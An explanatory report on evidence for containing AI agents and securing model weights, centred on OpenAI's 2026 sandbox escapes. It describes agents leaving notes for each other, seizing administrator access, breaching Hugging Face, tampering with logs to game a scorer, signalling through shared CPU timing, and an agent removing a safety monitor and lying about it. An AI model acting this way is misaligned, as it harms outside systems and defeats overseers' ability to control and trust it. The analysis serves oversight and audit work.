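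The proof's lack of PCI coverage matters for AI because the graphics chips that run large models usually connect as PCI devices. The engine is available on machines with Graviton5, a general-purpose processor, but Amazon's framework describes training and running models on machines with graphics chips or its own Trainium chips. The proof is strong evidence about ordinary cloud computers, but it probably doesn't yet establish much about the machines that hold model weights.

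Amazon has also verified its authorisation system, the software that decides whether to allow a request. Engineers write a model of how the software should behave and prove that the code matches it. The proofs run again after every change, and Amazon rejects any update that fails. This is good evidence that the code applies its access rules correctly, but the rules can still be bad. If a rule lets 600 researchers read the weights, the software will admit all 600, and possibly a thief who has taken over one of their accounts.

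A developer can go further and prove something about the rule itself, for example that no request from outside a named group can read the weights. That would catch a badly written rule, but it wouldn't verify the group's membership, so somebody would still have to check who is in it.

### Why a proof settles one link

A formal proof establishes a conditional statement, "if assumptions A hold, the system has property P". To use P in an argument about containment, a developer needs separate evidence for A, and may also need evidence about whatever P leaves out, such as leaks through shared processor hardware. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, addresses these leaks through hardware allocation. According to its paper *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers' virtual machines never share certain caches or processor threads. This design is sensible, but someone has to inspect the machines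 to check it.

The developer also has to deal with every attack route that avoids the verified component. Suppose thieves have six independent routes to the weights, each with a 1% chance of success in a year. Together these give the thieves about a 5.9% chance, and a flawless proof that closes one route lowers it only to about 4.9%.

A proof is far more useful if many attack routes pass through the same component. If all six routes had to cross one isolation layer, a proof that nothing gets through it would rule them all out, as long as its assumptions held. The best use of formal verification is therefore probably to put a small component where many routes meet and verify that component. Amazon's engineers did something similar when they separated the isolation engine from the rest of the hypervisor, which was too complex to verify easily.

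The same limit applies to a model that tries to escape on its own. If the proof's assumptions hold, an AI agent inside a verified virtual machine can't break the isolation the proof covers, however capable it is. It can still leave through a network connection that someone opened by mistake, and the proof would remain correct. Amazon doesn't rely on the proof alone. In a presentation, AWS (2026) also pointed to legally binding service terms that restrict its own operators' access.

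### Monitoring and incident history

Audits and reviews happen at intervals, while software can monitor a developer's systems continuously. It might check every hour that all known copies of the weights are encrypted, instead of checking a sample, and so quickly catch a changed setting. In the invented theft, this check would have passed every time because nobody had put the crash files on the list of copies. Monitoring for unusual behaviour would have had a better chance of catching the theft. Amazon watches for odd patterns in employees' access to sensitive resources, and similar monitoring might have flagged a dashboard contractor who read crash files for two months.

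A single theft of weights shows that the measures were not enough at the time, whatever the auditors found, but a clean history is much weaker evidence because a theft can go unnoticed. seL4's clean record is more informative because its developers run hundreds of tests on every code change, and a failed test is easier to notice than a theft of weights.

| Evidence | The measure exists | It is everywhere it should be | It works | All the measures are enough |
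|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Strong, for those who can see it | Strong, if reviewers have a complete list of systems | Some, if reviewers run tests | A direct judgement, but outsiders can rarely check it |
| SOC 2 Type I | Good, for one date | Only for systems in scope | None | Only against the company's own commitments |
| SOC 2 Type II | Good, for the whole period | Only for systems in scope | Good evidence that controls ran as designed, often from samples | Only against the company's own commitments |
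| ISO 27001 certificate | Some, for the controls the company chose | Only within the certificate's scope | Some | None, since the company sets its own tolerance for risk |
| Formal verification | Strong, for the verified component | None | Very strong, for the proved property under its assumptions | Settles one link |
| Penetration tests and red-team exercises | Some | Can reveal gaps | Good, against attackers like the testers | One success refutes it; failures give weak support |
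| Continuous monitoring | Strong, for what it checks | Strong, for systems on its list | Some, if it detects real misuse | Little |
| Incident history | Little | Can reveal gaps | Strong if bad, weak if clean | One theft refutes it; a clean record gives weak support |

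## How containment failed and was re-tested in 2026

Before July 2026, OpenAI had some of this evidence for the sandboxes in which it tests its models. It had designed them to keep agents off the internet, monitored its research network for intruders, and tested the sandboxes. In July, agents broke out of one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published that August, describes that sandbox as "tested and validated", so the case shows fairly directly that this kind of evidence was not enough to establish that the sandbox would contain agents.

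### What OpenAI had said about isolation

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) described "building comprehensive security measures directly into our infrastructure and models". Later that year, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was working with expert red-teaming organisations to improve its safety measures. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported this mainly as a way to stop criminals from misusing the models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "sufficiently minimize" the most serious risks during development but gave no figure for how often an agent might escape.

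Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with tools such as a command line, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connection separately. Agents sometimes need to install software, so they could fetch it from Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to download software, so agents with no internet access were connected to a service that had it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that these controls balanced security against usefulness, given what the company understood about the threat at the time.

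### Two months of warnings

On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. Other agents succeeded on 26 May, partly because of notes that agents had begun leaving for one another inside Artifactory. An internal team noticed some of this around the time it happened, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the notes or what they implied.

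A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it. The company took Artifactory offline, blocked the routes it knew about, and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July.

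The repairs seemed to work at first, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed later that day. But three failures rule out only success rates above about 63%. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt version came online, agents were on the internet again. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw.

The rebuild had also wiped the message board, but agents soon made a new one in a different form. These agents ran on a model that had been in training while the old board existed. OpenAI had repaired the server but was still using that model, which may have learned from the fault.

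### The breach of Hugging Face

ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and use security holes. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to find out the most its models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July.

Some agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the company's production systems, ran their own code on 41 of its server processes, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part.

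Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its data. It connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about activity inside its network. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster on that network.

By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the model's family was shut down, but OpenAI then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Shutting down a model can halt an escaped agent only if the developer knows everywhere the model is running.

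The failure involved more than one of the claims a developer can make about its measures. One problem was coverage. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't switched it on for these evaluations. The company estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitors for reviews of past runs to catch behaviour it already knew about, and any estimate that relies on such tuning will overstate how well they work.

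OpenAI also found that models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is good news for ChatGPT's users, but it doesn't help much with containment, because tests of a model's full abilities deliberately leave out these protections and the sandbox has to hold without them.

### What the outside investigators found

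Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the same name, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, the scoring program didn't make the check they were trying to get past, so this work gained them nothing.

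The agents were trying to score well, and an unsolvable question was enough to make them look outside the sandbox. Training may have made this more likely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models sometimes received rewards after exploiting their environment, which can reinforce the habit. Developers therefore can't assume that escape attempts are rare or that only a malicious model would make them.

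OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June and the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. Commenters on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the investigators couldn't query the main model, and one argued that the report shouldn't be called independent because OpenAI could redact it. Others noted that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its data proved inadequate. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

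The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it had taken part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, but the investigators saw no sign that the analyst was lying.

The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not that OpenAI's repairs work. METR has since asked for investigations that would also establish whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

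### The repairs and the failure on 20 September

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code. After pausing them, it cut many of its research clusters' outside connections, moved risky code into virtual machines, and added network barriers at two separate levels. It also began to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

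According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI stated, "Together, these controls provide defense in depth". More specifically, it claimed that it had built the new controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service could not by itself give an agent unauthorised access to the internet. This claim is much better than "tested and validated" because an observer can tell what would disprove it.

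Something close to that happened less than four weeks later. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes how, on 20 September, a research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the model tried to reach search engines directly, failed, and then used the misconfigured DNS service to question a public chatbot.

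OpenAI could reply that it was still installing the new controls in August and had said that some workloads needed further upgrades. If so, the design might be sound but the coverage incomplete, as with the monitors in July. OpenAI could also reply that its claim was about compromised services and that this service was only misconfigured, but that reply is weaker because using a badly configured service usually takes less skill than breaking into a sound one.

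Detection was much faster in September than in July. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to them. In September, the monitors flagged the model in under 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case soon afterwards. OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and somebody cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's August rules, responders should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is a false alarm. If this alert counted as very severe, they missed that limit by about two hours.

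OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It blocked the route at two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model.

Security specialists can also misconfigure their tests. On 29 July the security firm Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in one of Irregular's own tests. According to OpenAI, Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them some. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. The model didn't need a clever escape, and a red team could have attacked the sandbox's software for months without learning that someone would later connect it to the internet by mistake.

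### What OpenAI tested before the restart

Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI described the tests behind this decision on 23 October. It had set teams of agents, running on its most capable hacking models, to attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents had the code and configuration details, which an ordinary intruder would have to discover. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries, and communicating with agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate from them.

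They managed all of these. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in services that OpenAI runs, and used them to leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

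The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is the closest the quoted statement comes to a criterion for restarting training. It would still allow a route that took real effort to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors could detect. The September escape might also have met this criterion, since the monitors detected it within 15 minutes.

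The statement, as The Tribune quotes it, gives no number of attempts, no success rate and no criterion set in advance for delaying the restart. The Tribune's account describes testing, then repairs, then the restart, and doesn't mention a second round of attacks on the repaired system. Suppose that 2,000 attempts uncovered ten flaws, OpenAI fixed all ten, and 300 further attempts failed. Only those 300 would count towards an upper bound on the attack success rate for the repaired system, and that bound would be about 1% per attempt.

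Even a 1% chance of escape per agent would be far too high for a company that runs agents in such numbers. If 1,200 agents tried to escape, each with an independent 1% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. To keep the chance of any escape below 5%, the chance per agent would have to be about 0.004%, and supporting that figure would take some 70,000 failed attempts in a row. AI agents could conceivably make that many attempts, but the agents in July weren't independent because they shared what they learned. Testing agents that work alone would therefore miss part of the danger.

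The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI plans to keep testing and acknowledges that more capable models might find weaknesses its security teams have missed. Continued testing is the right response, but it means the evidence has to be renewed with every stronger model.

### Training without the live internet

The larger change was that frontier models now train on a stored copy of parts of the web, where they can practise searching and browsing without contacting real sites. This removes many routes out at once, including some that nobody has discovered, so it's probably worth more than any single repair. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges that running and monitoring the experiments still requires some outside connections, so some routes remain.

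OpenAI has also stated a firmer requirement, that it must always be able to keep a frontier model from gaining "unauthorized, arbitrary access to the live internet", a phrase The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* takes from TechCrunch. This is more useful than "sufficiently minimize" because an escape could show that OpenAI had failed to meet it. But the word "arbitrary" weakens the requirement. The model had only limited access in September, so OpenAI might say that even a repeat of that incident would not be a breach. The company intends to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't specified which safeguards those would be.

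Agents can also communicate while offline. In one test, agents on separate virtual machines exchanged secrets without a network connection or shared files by using the timing of the processor they shared. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover this kind of leak. OpenAI responded by adding checks to its monitoring, so isolating agents from one another now depends at least partly on detecting violations.

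Two reports give reason to worry about that dependence. The Vanguard USA reports that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.

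That review ran from 21 July to 11 August and examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. Each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to internal code and some staff. OpenAI told the researchers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the patches. The review therefore can't serve as an outside check on the containment OpenAI relied on when it restarted training in October.

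Anthropic, which had also disclosed hacking incidents in July, began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI described its offline environment. That two competitors accepted this inconvenience suggests both doubted they could contain a model with live internet access, but it doesn't show how well either can contain an offline model.

### Control Room and the November overview

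To address a separate problem exposed by the failed automatic stop in September, OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November. The system can halt any research job that uses agents. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every such job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an order to stop it. If Control Room breaks down, no research job can get output from a model.

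This is good design. Research code changes constantly, so OpenAI put the control in a smaller, more uniform layer that every request must cross. That layer would be a reasonable first choice for a company that wanted to formally verify one component of its containment.

The 35 seconds, though, begin when somebody or some monitor gives the order. The time an agent has is

T = detection + decision + stopping

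If detection takes 15 minutes and the decision is instant, the 35 seconds are about 4% of the total. On 27 June, the on-call staff saw the alert and advised that nobody needed to stop the run, so Control Room would have made no difference. It would have helped in September if the delay came from the stopping mechanism, but not if responders spent two hours deciding what to do.

Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Control Room could have cut off the earlier agents without removing that material.

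In its November overview, OpenAI concludes that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone". It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and then to the public, and each research job that uses agents needs an approved safety case. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, but this wording doesn't commit it to doing so every time.

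The offline environment applies mainly to the first of these stages. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to a summary of the overview by IT之家, a Chinese technology site. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. Evidence that a model stayed inside an offline sandbox is little help in judging whether these safeguards will stop it once it has that access.

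Time without an escape would slowly add some evidence that containment works. If no agent escaped in the 48 days between the restart and the overview on 18 November, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of another year without an escape at about 12%, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. OpenAI also has its test results and other knowledge, so its own estimate could reasonably be higher. But it should take into account that its record looked clean in June, even though agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May. Since July, the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

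### What carries over to stolen weights

The July breach showed that OpenAI's sandbox was not sufficient to contain the agents inside it, but it did not establish whether a criminal gang could copy the company's model weights. An agent starts inside the sandbox with a computer and permission to run code, while a thief might start with a bribed employee or a supplier's stolen login. The red-team goals that OpenAI has described don't include either of these routes.

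Escaping also takes far less data than stealing a model's weights. An agent that can send a few questions to a chatbot has escaped, but if that connection carried 10 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights over it would take about three years. A developer could therefore fail to contain its agents while its weights remained fairly safe from theft.

Even a perfectly sealed training environment wouldn't protect a second copy of the weights stored elsewhere. After the breach, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began to change the encryption keys. These are sensible measures against theft, but they depend on knowing where every copy is. OpenAI found one version still running six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down, which gives reason to question whether it had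 located every copy.

Some of the repairs help against both escape and weight theft. Tighter limits on outgoing traffic should make theft harder, because anyone stealing weights over a network has to send them out. Before claiming this benefit, OpenAI would need to test the limits as a defence against theft, using attackers who start from the position a thief would and try to copy the weights.

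## Who can check the evidence, and what the law asks

OpenAI published too little about its October tests for outsiders to judge whether its repaired systems were secure. One legitimate reason to withhold details is that they could help attackers.

### The case for secrecy

A convincing public argument that containment is sufficient would list the routes an attacker might take, the controls on each route, and the tests those controls have passed. It would also have to include the weaknesses in the defences, because readers shouldn't trust an argument that lists none. But publishing all this could give a thief information that might otherwise take months of slow and risky work to gather.

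A report can help a thief even if it admits no weakness. Suppose there are 20 routes to the weights, only one is open, and a thief has time to try two. If she chooses at random, she has a 10% chance of getting in. The developer then publishes an accurate list of 15 routes that have withstood thorough testing. She now chooses from the other five, so her chance rises to 40%.

Publishing a report can also undermine the evidence in it. If a red team had to find its own way around the developer's network, its failures are evidence about thieves who would have to do the same. A thief who has read the report knows more than the red team did, and the developer can't make that information secret again.

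The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A developer can apply the same rule by giving its red team every document it plans to publish, so that readers of those documents gain no advantage over the testers. OpenAI partly did this in October, when it gave its attacking agents code and configuration details. But the rule works less well for a whole company than for a cipher, because some weaknesses take months to repair and publishing them in the meantime would be foolish.

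The developer can keep the map of its defences secret and still publish the claim, the method of testing, the tester's name and the verdict. In the example, it could write that 15 of 20 routes had passed, without naming the routes. The thief's chance would stay at 10%, and readers would learn that a quarter of the routes were untested. They would still have to trust someone who had seen the map, and that person shouldn't work for the developer.

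### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for giving outsiders that role. It defines this auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", and an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information. They would cover model theft, misuse and misbehaviour. They would compare the company with its own policies and also with industry best practice, which matters because a company can fully comply with a weak policy.

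The proposal would protect company secrets using methods from mergers and other audits. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Different auditors can examine different parts of the company. The full report goes to the board, executives and sometimes a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

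This doesn't remove the risk entirely, because every auditor who learns where the defences are weak is another person a thief could bribe or hack. But developers already accept this risk when they hire penetration testers.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so a developer could do badly in an audit at a high AAL.

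| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, an overview of its safeguards, some documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least months | Partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, safety documents, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
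| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data, internal messages about safety and security, any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, visits at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

An AAL-1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether somebody could steal the model. At AAL-2, auditors can detect basic failures of security controls and check most or all of the developer's safety case. They would have directly verified every important part of the developer's information security only at AAL-3.

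A sceptical outsider who wants to know whether containment would stop an SL3 gang therefore needs something close to AAL-3. According to the proposal, this might be feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon after January 2026. Even then, the auditors could miss weaknesses unknown to the industry, such as flaws in open-source code like those OpenAI's agents found in October.

Cost probably isn't the main obstacle. The proposal's very loose estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. An AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as mounting a single attack at the top of RAND's range for SL3.

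An audit can also go out of date in days or weeks. The proposal would attach conditions to each conclusion and downgrade the conclusion when any condition no longer held. An audit of OpenAI's training environment in August, for example, should have lapsed by October, when the company took that environment off the live internet. The new environment may well be safer, but the auditor would not have examined it.

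### Keeping the auditor independent

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company, that audit firms not depend heavily on one client, and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. In other industries, getting 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client often counts as heavy dependence. An AI auditor might struggle to stay below that because so few companies build frontier models.

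Under the proposal, auditors would also keep assurance separate from consulting, and companies would use standard contracts so that they can't shop around for a friendly auditor. The proposal calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards a system in which the audited company doesn't pay the auditor directly.

Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI companies. People who do this work can be expected to favour more of it. Still, the paper's scale is useful for judging the engagements that these three organisations have since accepted.

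### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, OpenAI published the areas it wants assessors to cover and the principles it wants them to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these include time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is a sensible answer to the secrecy problem, provided it has a time limit.

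On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
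- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. A broader assessment of the monitors awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training. The two also intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
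- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assessments covers theft of weights, such as a criminal gang or a bribed employee copying a model. Some of the work by Apollo and METR bears on whether OpenAI would notice an agent trying to escape, which is one part of containment. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

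The access is also narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

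OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. It is true that embedded assessments in particular lack standards, but METR had proposed in October that researchers should ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to an employee's, so OpenAI knew what at least one of its assessors wanted.

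Slack messages matter as evidence because formal documents seldom record everything that goes wrong. An assessor who saw only OpenAI's written policy on alerts might never learn that on-call staff let a run continue after the alert in June.

Apollo's publication terms are better than its access terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined. Any such refusals in the final report will deserve close attention.

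All of this depends on employees being willing to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and the three think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are hardly neutral, and the dismissals may have been justified, but they could reasonably make other employees more cautious around assessors.

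Goodfire's role is the hardest to reconcile with the independence rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its main audience is OpenAI, the company it examines, and its tasks include debugging and improving alignment, which is closer to consulting than to auditing. The work might make OpenAI's models considerably safer, but it isn't much of a check on the company.

Apollo's engagement resembles AAL-2 in length and depth, while Transluce's is closer to AAL-1. But AAL-2 covers the company's practices more broadly, while Apollo will examine only four claims about subversion. Even excellent reports from all four organisations would not establish whether OpenAI's protection of its weights is sufficient.

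### Outside checks at other companies

Anthropic was the first to pledge employee-level access, and the value of its programme will depend on the same details of scope, access and publication. Both companies were already letting outsiders test models around the time of release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments going back to GPT-4 in March 2023, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR takes no payment for these assessments, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. It therefore has no fees to lose by criticising a company, but the company could still stop cooperating.

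These tests are often very short. The blogger miclchen found in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5, and Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Assessors can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research says in *Scheming research* that it declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Most of these tests concern what a model can do or is inclined to do, not how well the developer protects it.

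The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest promise of outside checking. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its part as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls" and presents the four November agreements as support for that commitment.

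The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It may still have done some good, since OpenAI announced outside assessments within seven weeks of signing. But if those assessments count towards the promise, a company can apparently make progress towards keeping it without letting anyone examine the security of its weights.

### What the EU and three American states require

A law can require a developer to describe its security, follow its own framework, or show that its security is sufficient. The last requirement is the most demanding, and the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to it. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models.

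Under Measure 6.1 of the code, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet this goal. Appendix 4 lists measures to use, and a developer that departs from the list must still achieve the same objectives. The appendix treats a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems as an insider threat, which is probably why OpenAI's governance framework puts sandboxes under that heading.

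Appendix 4 also calls for security assurance, including outside security reviews and red-team exercises. The developer has to explain in its report to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet the goal, which means arguing that they are sufficient. Giving the full argument to a regulator and not to the public is a sensible way to handle secrecy. The requirement is weakened because the developer sets the goal itself and doesn't have to state what chance of theft it would accept. The AI Office would need to challenge weak goals as well as weak arguments.

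California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they don't have to prove that their measures are sufficient. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights, how they use third parties to assess their safeguards, and how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework.

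*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the law. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the supporting evidence, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. This is a reasonable way to learn about a fast-changing technology, but it works only if those bodies do verify the claims. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers.

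SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can read it later.

Its incident-reporting rules are narrow. As passed, they cover theft of weights or loss of control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. Separate provisions cover catastrophes and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If a thief copied a company's best model without hurting anyone, the theft alone would not trigger a report, even though it would be the clearest evidence that containment had failed.

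New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have forced them to argue that their safeguards were adequate. The final version dropped this ban and, like SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

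Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which is a real improvement because someone outside the company will check regularly. But the law is built on developers' own frameworks, so auditors will probably check whether a developer kept the commitments in its framework, and one that promised only "appropriate" security could pass every year.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The first page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of another law can still support a claim under it.

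The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The office also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

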